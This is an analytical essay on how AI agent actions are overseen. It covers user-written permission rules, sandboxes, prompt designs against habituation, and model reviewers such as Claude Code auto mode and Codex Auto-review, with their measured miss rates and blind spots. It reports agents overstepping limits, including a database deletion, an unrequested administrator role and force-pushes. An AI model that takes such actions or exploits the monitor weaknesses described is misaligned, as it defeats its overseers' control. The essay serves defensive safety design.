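
Yan tested whether rules people write themselves protect them better than approving each action. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

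There were three groups:

- **Per-action approval (34 people):** Participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review (44 people):** A model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules (35 people):** Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

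| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the per-action group (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the automatic-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

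Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40 per cent but did not clearly save time. The adjusted saving was 13 seconds, and the data are compatible with anything from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people write the rules only once.

### Why the rules protected people less

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules didn't decide anything in advance. An "ask" rule prompts the user each time, and participants approved two thirds of the overreach they saw in those prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

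The few "never" rules worked fairly well. They blocked 31 overreach actions, at the cost of 11 required ones.

One reason for choosing "ask" is that the categories were broad. A "never" rule for deletions would stop the assistant from clearing out junk mail, while an "allow" rule would let it permanently delete an old timesheet. But breadth can't be the whole explanation. For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", even though every private-data action in the study was overreach and "never" would have blocked no required actions. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so keeping their options open was reasonable.

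It is harder to explain why people with rules approved more of what they saw. Selection could explain part of the difference, since those most opposed to an action could write a "never" rule and then not see the prompt. That would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts, but it wouldn't by itself cause more overreach to run, because the rules would block actions these people would have refused anyway. Yet 60 per cent of overreach ran in this group, compared with 40 per cent under per-action approval.

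People may have felt they had already been careful by choosing "ask", but Yan did not test this. Some did change their minds. Participants' "ask" rules produced prompts for 56 overreach actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They also felt about as in control as the other groups, so users of such a system might not notice that it protects them less.

Yan randomly assigned the early participants but then recruited more people only for the group with rules, which weakens the comparison. Without these later participants, that group had just 16 people, but the gap between it and per-action approval was even larger, at 25.0 points. The analysis of approvals was exploratory and compared people who saw different sets of prompts, so it can't establish that writing rules makes people more permissive. The study also covered a single simulated day, with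 nobody's money or data at stake.

Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts that an "ask" rule would produce. The software could also propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has repeatedly approved while still asking about new ones. That would work only if the earlier approvals weren't careless. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would be fine for a calendar entry but dangerous for granting an administrator role, because the grant would go through whenever nobody was watching.

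Another option is to have a model write the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that one system that does this, AgentSpec, produced only about 71 per cent of the necessary rules.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission prompts.

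The difference suggests that people read plans more closely. A plan arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, and it describes the work in ordinary language. The user can also reject it without making the agent redo any work.

But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. They may prefer a different design, or realise from the plan that they described the task badly. A plan also contains many decisions. If a task involved 16 actions and the user had an independent 3 per cent chance of refusing each one, they would refuse at least one in 39 per cent of tasks. Both of Anthropic's figures could therefore come from users who were no more careful with plans than with prompts.

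Neither figure measures how often users catch excessive grants. Anthropic could measure this by planting an excessive grant in some plans, as it planted dangerous commands in its coding study, and counting how many users object to it.

Even a careful reader can only judge what the plan contains, so the plan would have to name the role, and the software would have to stop the agent from using a different one later. Salerno and colleagues recommend keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. For example, if Claude couldn't attach the read-only role and switched to the administrator role, the software should treat the switch as a new request.

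Detailed plans take longer to read and go out of date sooner. An agent often discovers what it needs only by trying something, so a strict comparison with the plan would bring back some of the prompts the plan was supposed to replace.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces prompts because the agent needs no approval for actions inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic measured this, how many people were involved or what they were working on.

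The sandbox uses operating system features to let commands change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts. If the agent tries to go beyond them, the user receives a request. Anthropic argues that both the file and network limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

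The main advantage of a sandbox is that these limits work even if the user isn't paying attention. Its effect on how well people review the remaining prompts is less certain. An 84 per cent reduction would turn 60 prompts into about 10. Based on the figures from Anthropic's coding study, that might keep the reviewer's catch rate near 17 per cent instead of letting it fall to 5 per cent. People might also read prompts more carefully if they were rarer and more often important, but Anthropic's post contains no evidence on this.

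A sandbox also can't determine what an agent should be allowed to do in an outside account. It controls which servers a command can reach, but the commands that attach the read-only role and the administrator role go to the same server, so the sandbox can only block both or allow both. The cloud provider makes the change on its own computers, where the sandbox has no effect.

The sandbox may not cover every route to the account either. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while file tools and connections to outside tools still run directly on the user's computer. It adds that any setup with network access can leak data the agent can read. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its designs partly because of failures along permitted network routes.

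Users can also draw the boundary in the wrong place. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live service's production database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* attributes this to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

For outside accounts, the limit has to be on the credential, the password or token that the agent uses to log in. The web version of Claude Code does this for git, a system programmers use to store and share code. The agent holds only a restricted credential. A separate program outside the sandbox checks what the agent is trying to do, including which branch (version of the code) it would change, and only then adds the real credential.

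A similar program for cloud accounts could attach the read-only billing role and refuse every other role, so the agent would not need to ask a person for confirmation. However, someone would have to build and maintain such checks for each kind of account.

### Prompts that make people read

Some decisions will still reach a person, so the design of the prompt matters, and one option is to vary its appearance. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that repeatedly changing a warning's appearance can counter the habituation seen in brain-imaging research. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, concludes that varied warnings slow habituation but eventually lose their effect. Brain responses are also only indirect evidence of whether someone will refuse a dangerous request.

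Another idea is to disable the "yes" button until the person has dealt with the key information. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested several such designs. In one experiment, 573 people who thought they were evaluating online games saw a game request extra permissions. Some were asked to allow a harmless website cookie, and others to allow access to every file on their computer.

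| Prompt design | Refused access to all files | Refused the cookie |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompt | 49% | 43% |
| Key field in high-contrast colours | 62% | 38% |
| Moving highlight and a ten-second wait | 81% | 76% |
| Moving highlight, then dragging the pointer across the key field | 70% | 51% |
| Retyping the key field | 93% | 77% |

The ten-second wait made people refuse almost as many harmless requests as dangerous ones, so it seems mainly to have discouraged them from approving requests. With retyping, people caught the largest share of dangerous requests but also refused 77 per cent of harmless ones. Only 28 to 37 people tested each alternative design for each type of request. Retyping was the only design reliably better than the ordinary prompt, and only when the researchers counted just the people who had unknowingly granted access to all files.

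Whether retyping is worth the false blocks depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, a wanted action brought a benefit of 10 and an unwanted one caused a loss of 20. With those values and the rates in the table, retyping does better than an ordinary prompt only if more than about 28 per cent of requests are excessive. If the loss is 200, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. Retyping is therefore a sensible design for granting an administrator role but a poor one for everyday commands.

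### How long the effect lasts

A good design also has to work after people have seen it many times. In another experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people repeatedly dismiss the same dialog, then changed its key field to tell them to press "no". With the designs that delayed people, between 44 and 74 per cent pressed "no" the first time this instruction appeared, compared with at most 20 per cent with the other designs.

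The researchers' 2014 follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, also tested people who had seen the dialog only a few times. With an ordinary dialog, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. It had no such effect with the two designs that made people retype the field or drag the pointer across it.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the dragging test in *Replication* and found that the effect did not last as long. The table shows the share of people who responded to the change immediately.

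| Study and design | After 1 earlier dialog | After 20 earlier dialogs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2014, ordinary | 47% | 21% |
| 2014, dragging | 58% | 55% |
| 2019, ordinary | 28% | 15% |
| 2019, dragging | 55% | 37% |

In the 2019 test, dragging lost about a third of its effect but still did more than twice as well as the ordinary dialog. In a larger experiment with 1,236 people and a more realistic task, Busse and colleagues found that dragging offset nearly all of the rise in wrong approvals after 20 dialogs.

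In the same experiment, wrong approvals fell by 12 to 14 percentage points when participants earned a small bonus for correct approvals and lost all of it for a wrong one. This supports the suspicion that people are less careful in studies that don't penalize mistakes. It also suggests that feedback matters, because these participants lost money immediately, whereas someone who approves an excessive role may never learn it was a mistake.

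These tests took minutes, and none involved an AI agent. Someone who retypes a role's name every week for a year may learn to do it without thinking. The median time to complete the dragging step fell with practice, from 37 seconds the first time to under five seconds later on.

Habituation to one kind of message can also spread to others that look similar. A prompt to grant dangerous access should therefore look different from routine prompts and appear rarely enough to stay unfamiliar.

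### Narrow grants that expire

A mistaken approval does less damage if it covers little and expires soon. A narrow grant covers a particular action on a particular resource. As Yan describes it, ConLeash, the system presented in *Options, Not Clicks*, reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. Under such limits, permission to attach the billing viewer role to *cost-reports* would not extend to another role or account. But narrower grants cover fewer future actions, so they lead to more prompts.

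An administrator role that someone needs for an hour of maintenance can be set to expire when the hour is over. But an hour is enough time to copy data. The holder could also create a second administrator account that doesn't expire, so the software would need to check for such changes as well as remove the original role.

Access can also expire while someone still needs it. A monthly cost report would fail if the billing role lasted only an hour, and after a few failures the user would probably ask for permanent access. A read-only role might reasonably last for months, and an administrator role for an hour.

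### Second approvers

The software can require approval from two people for rare grants that could do great damage. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar principle in 1975, arguing that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one.

If two reviewers each independently catch half of the bad requests, together they catch 75 per cent. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, they catch about 25 per cent. Both combined figures are probably too high, because a request that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the other.

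Each reviewer may also relax because someone else is checking. If this reduced each reviewer's catch rate from 50 per cent to below about 29 per cent, the pair would catch less than one reviewer working alone. Two reviewers would also block more harmless requests than one, almost 10 per cent if each refused 5 per cent.

A second approver is most useful if they know something the first approver doesn't and answer without seeing the first approver's decision. For example, the owner of the cloud account may know immediately what an administrator role allows. The second approver also needs the authority to refuse a colleague's request.

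No published experiment seems to have tested second approvers for agents' requests. The closest evidence comes from a 2007 laboratory study in which Brustoloni and Salomón used security dialogs that varied with the context and told users that other people could read their answers. Busse and colleagues report that this combination resisted habituation, but they consider auditing the answers too much work for many everyday uses. It would be much less work for a role that a company grants a few times a year.

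### Applying the options to the billing role

The table shows what each method would probably have done in the billing-role incident.

| Method | Likely result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask" rule for role changes | A person sees a prompt and may approve it | A prompt for every role change |
| "Never" rule for administrator roles | The software blocks the grant | Someone must lift the rule for real administrative work |
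| Plan approval | The user can catch the mistake if the plan names the role | Longer plans to read |
| Sandbox | It blocks both roles or allows both | Little protection inside the cloud account |
| Restricted credential | The agent can attach only the billing viewer role | Setting up the limits for each kind of account |
| Retyping the key field | The reviewer has to type "full administrator" to approve | More refusals of harmless requests |
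| Expiring grant | The wrong role is active only for a limited time | Access may end in the middle of a job |
| Second approver | The account's owner may notice the mistake | Delay and a second person's time |

The "never" rule and the restricted credential are the best options here because neither relies on anyone noticing the mistake. In Claude Code, a deny rule could block commands that name the administrator role. Anthropic also lets organisations set rules for the automatic reviewer that apply even when a user requests the action. Either kind of rule could miss a custom role with a harmless name and the same powers as the administrator role, so it would be safer to have the cloud account check what a role allows.

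With those limits in place, Claude could attach the billing viewer role after an ordinary prompt, or without one if the user had named the role in the request. Someone who needed full administrative control could ask for an exception. The software could then make the reviewer retype the role in a distinctive prompt, require the account owner's approval, and remove the role after an hour. These steps might take several minutes, but that matters little if the company needs them only a few times a year.

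## Replacing the human reviewer with a model

A deny rule or a restricted credential works even when nobody is paying attention, but only against dangers someone foresaw. For other actions, the software can send the decision to a person, who may approve without looking, or to a second model. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented system that uses a model this way. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presents it as a middle option between constant prompts and no checks.

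### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the reviewing model. Anthropic describes three groups:

1. **Actions covered by rules.** The user's standing rules still apply, and tools that only read or search files run automatically. Auto mode sets aside rules that would let the agent run any code, such as one allowing every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip review.
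2. **Edits to files inside the project.** These run without review because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. **Everything else.** The reviewer judges shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere. A command that attaches a cloud role belongs here.

The reviewing model starts with a fast check, in which it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If its first answer is to block, the same model reasons through the same material before giving a final answer. This is a form of deferral in which doubtful cases go to a slower check instead of a person.

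The reviewer's instructions distinguish actions that relate to the user's goal from actions the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster. The deletion relates to the request, but the job could belong to someone else, so the reviewer should block it. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

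### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent that has misunderstood a task can justify its mistake persuasively. Anthropic also removes tool results, since these may contain hostile text from a file or web page.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When it saw the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on overreach. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the least but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The user's messages therefore help mainly by showing the reviewer what it can allow.

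The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since had the software supply some facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public, so they don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent. The second agent gets its instructions from the first, so a reviewer watching only the second agent would see every task as something the user requested. Auto mode therefore reviews the delegation, then the second agent's actions, then its report.

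### The March results

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast check alone and for the full system.

| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach allowed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data allowed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95 per cent of the false blocks, but it also overturns some correct ones, so the share of overreach that gets through more than doubles.

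Whether this is a good trade depends on the action. With the earlier example's benefit of 10 and loss of 20, using the fast check alone would be better only if more than about 28 per cent of the reviewed actions were overreach. If the loss is 200, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower in practice, because an agent can often find another way to do the task after a false block. The slower check therefore seems worthwhile for everyday commands, but a company might reasonably skip it for role changes and accept more false blocks.

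The 17 per cent figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore omits overreach that nobody noticed, which is probably harder to catch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) also points out that such tests by a product's maker cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

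Even with a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, most of the reviewer's blocks could be mistakes, because overreach may be rarer than false blocks. If one reviewed action in 1,000 is overreach, then out of 100,000 actions the reviewer would correctly block 83 of the 100 overreaching actions and wrongly block about 400 others, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Someone who looked through the blocked actions could easily get into the habit of approving them.

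### Mistaking one consent for another

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise Claude to force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

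This is a serious weakness for access control, where the main question is usually the scope of consent. Permission to use a resource covers a particular recipient, certain operations and often a limited time. A reviewer that only looks for signs of consent will find them in a request like "sort out billing access for finance", but the request doesn't specify whether finance may change payment settings or keep the access after the audit.

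By this standard, the billing-role incident was an easy case. The user had asked for "read-only" access, which the administrator role plainly contradicted. Without that wording, the reviewer would have had much less information to judge by.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines a user's "effective mandate" as what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised, which is what the reviewer needs to determine. The paper scores how far an agent exceeds this mandate separately from how much harm the excess could do. An unrequested read-only role might exceed the mandate but do little harm, whereas an unrequested administrator role would score badly on both. Auto mode's typical mistake is misjudging the mandate, so making the reviewer better at recognising harm wouldn't fix it.

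Auto mode now defines consent narrowly. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reviewer blocks some actions by default, including granting cloud or repository permissions. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. These rules are sensible, but the reviewer still has to apply them correctly, and its instructions were already strict about consent when it made the March mistakes.

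The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", even if it would normally allow the action. But it rereads those limits from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them. This is probably how Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost her instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### When the decision returns to a person

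When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user sees ordinary permission prompts again. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

Only blocks trigger this fallback. If the reviewer wrongly allows an administrator role, no prompt appears and the user may never find out. The fallback therefore protects against an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions and a reviewer that is too strict, but not against the 17 per cent of overreach that the reviewer lets through.

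Random false blocks would rarely trigger the prompt to a person, because at a rate of 0.4 per cent it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 blocks. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer model lacks information about the company's systems. People will therefore often find that the action in the prompt is harmless, which prepares them poorly to catch a harmful one.

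Auto mode removes most permission prompts, and it also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, unless the user's instructions call for questions. Some of the questions Claude then skips would have established what the user was consenting to. Asking "Does finance need to change anything, or only see the costs?", for example, could prevent the kind of mistake that the reviewer tends to miss.

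### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's model-graded audit of flagged sessions also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. The grading model scored harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

Harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This comparison involved people doing their own work, unlike the study with paid testers.

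But the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems were about 2.6 times as likely to flag a session in auto mode, the two modes could have had the same rate of serious harm overall. That is possible because the systems might flag a session for an attempt that the reviewer blocked, even if nothing bad happened. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

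Users also chose their own mode, and because Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, they may have kept their riskiest work under manual approval. Many manual-approval users had also written broad standing rules approving actions in advance, so some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends such rules. The comparison is therefore a fair test of manual approval as people had set it up, but not of human judgement.

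A subtler problem is that the grading could favour auto mode. When a harmful action gets past auto mode's reviewer, it is often because a model wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the action as requested and leave it out of the 2.4 per cent. People who approve harmful actions by hand have no particular reason to make the same mistakes as the grader, so the grader would be less likely to miss those actions.

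One bias probably works in the other direction. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. If sessions in auto mode contain more actions, they also have more opportunities for harm. The comparison is modest evidence in favour of auto mode, but establishing that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half would require assigning users to a mode at random.

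### From preview to default

Auto mode began as a research preview for Anthropic's Team plan. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments despite its safeguards. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude through cloud providers.

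The default now applies more widely. Anthropic's documentation says that, from version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and with every provider. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, confirms this based on a check of the product on 12 November. Sessions still start in manual mode if an organisation uses the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Automated runs with no user present also start in manual mode, and Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for its approval in advance.

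In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published results from August all concern Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. People who use the apps for email and documents may give vaguer instructions, which would make it harder to tell what they have authorised.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, while everything inside the sandbox runs without review. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

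- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.
- 720 needed review, and Auto-review approved 713 of them.
- Of the seven it refused, Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three.

A person therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720, which fits OpenAI's estimate that Auto-review stops to ask a person about 200 times less often.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the system "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it doesn't widen the sandbox. The table compares the system with auto mode.

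| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's explanations | Removed | Includes those shown to the user, but not hidden reasoning |
| Tool results | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | Permission prompts return | The agent's turn ends |
| Overreach caught | 83% of 52 real actions | 90.3% of artificial cases |

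With more context, Auto-review could check whether a job belongs to the user, which auto mode's reviewer can't do. But it also reads the agent's account and the text the tools returned. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and they advise against treating it as a guarantee of security.

The two catch rates in the table don't show which reviewer is better, because the tests cover different actions and artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. If the users were right, the false-block rate was about 0.9 per cent, but some users may have carelessly approved requests that Auto-review was right to refuse.

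Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products by trying to hijack the agents with hostile content. None of the attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about auto mode's reviewer, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models even with permission checks skipped. The test is more informative about OpenAI's safeguards. Without them, 19.03 per cent of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the sandbox and Auto-review together seem to have stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

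In Auto-review, a user can approve an action that the reviewer refused, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse it again if company policy forbids it. For example, approving the billing viewer role this way would not authorise any other role.

The sandbox boundary is a weak point for access decisions. With the network switched off, a command that attaches a cloud role would have to go to review. But if the user had already opened the network to the cloud provider, the command could run inside the sandbox without Auto-review.

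### Judging effects instead of commands

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticises automatic reviewers for judging a command's text without knowing what the command will do. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a restorable copy of the workspace and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. If the reviewer blocks the command, the software restores the earlier state.

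In a test of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of tasks with Caper and in 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with six existing systems. Each system attempted each task only once, but the difference is large.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its workspace, so it switches off outside network access. It can't try out a role change first, because the change takes effect on the cloud provider's computers. For access decisions, the nearest equivalent to a trial run would be to give the reviewer the provider's own description of what the role allows.

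### Are people indispensable?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, by Wang, Li and Tian, argues that human participation is indispensable because only users know what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out a lot, including how much risk the user will accept, and a more capable model can't supply information it never received. The paper cites research in which agents that could ask questions did up to 74 per cent better on programming tasks with incomplete instructions. It adds that anyone who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewing model too.

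Anthropic argues that, for typical users, a model is a safer reviewer than a human. In its coding study, the automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

Both arguments can be right. Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment, so they had little private knowledge of what "their" project needed. The study measured whether people notice a clearly dangerous command and gave them almost no chance to use the advantage that Wang and colleagues attribute to human reviewers. But that advantage doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't read the prompt or doesn't know what the role allows.

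Wang and colleagues are most convincing about ambiguous requests. If a user asks for "billing access" but wants read-only access without saying so, no model can reliably work that out. However, a reviewer that doesn't know what the user wants can still block the action until the user says more. The argument establishes that authorisation has to come from a person, but not that the person has to review each action. They could instead state the limits in the request, answer a question before the work begins or write a rule. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest having models find ambiguities before a task starts.

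The user's intent also does not always determine whether an action is allowed. A company may forbid an administrator role that an employee sincerely wants. Organisations can set rules for auto mode's reviewer for this purpose, so these limits still come from people other than the user.

The paper's claim that "no deployed system trusts an LLM alone" holds for auto mode as a whole but often fails for its individual actions. The claim rests on a survey of 21 products up to April 2026, all of which used approvals, rules or limits set by people. Auto mode has these too, but if no rule covers a shell command and the reviewer model allows it, the command runs on the model's decision alone.

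The survey also found no product that automatically checked an agent's actions against the user's request. Auto mode does this, and it was already available as a preview in March. Wang and colleagues treat the industry's reliance on people as large-scale evidence that people are necessary. By that reasoning, Claude Code's later change of default would be evidence against their view. Neither inference is strong, because companies also choose safeguards for convenience and cost.

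Anthropic argues that typical human review is worse than its model's, yet it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice makes sense if those users are more careful than typical reviewers. One customer in Vorwerck's article, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. He has a specific reason to pay attention and knows the systems. But telling users to review changes themselves doesn't make them careful or teach them what a cloud role allows.

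In auto mode, a user can write an "ask" rule that brings up a prompt for every role change. According to the order of checks in Anthropic's documentation, that prompt replaces the model's review. A user who adds the rule as an extra precaution but then approves without looking would therefore be less safe than without it.

Requiring approval from both the model and a person would be safer. Suppose the model misses 17 per cent of excessive grants and the person catches 13.6 per cent, as the testers did with dangerous commands. If their mistakes were independent, about 15 per cent of excessive grants would get past both, compared with 86 per cent if the person decided alone. With a careful person who catches 75 per cent, only about 4 per cent would get through. Their mistakes probably overlap, so more would get through in practice, but even a careless reviewer could no longer approve a role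 that the model had blocked.
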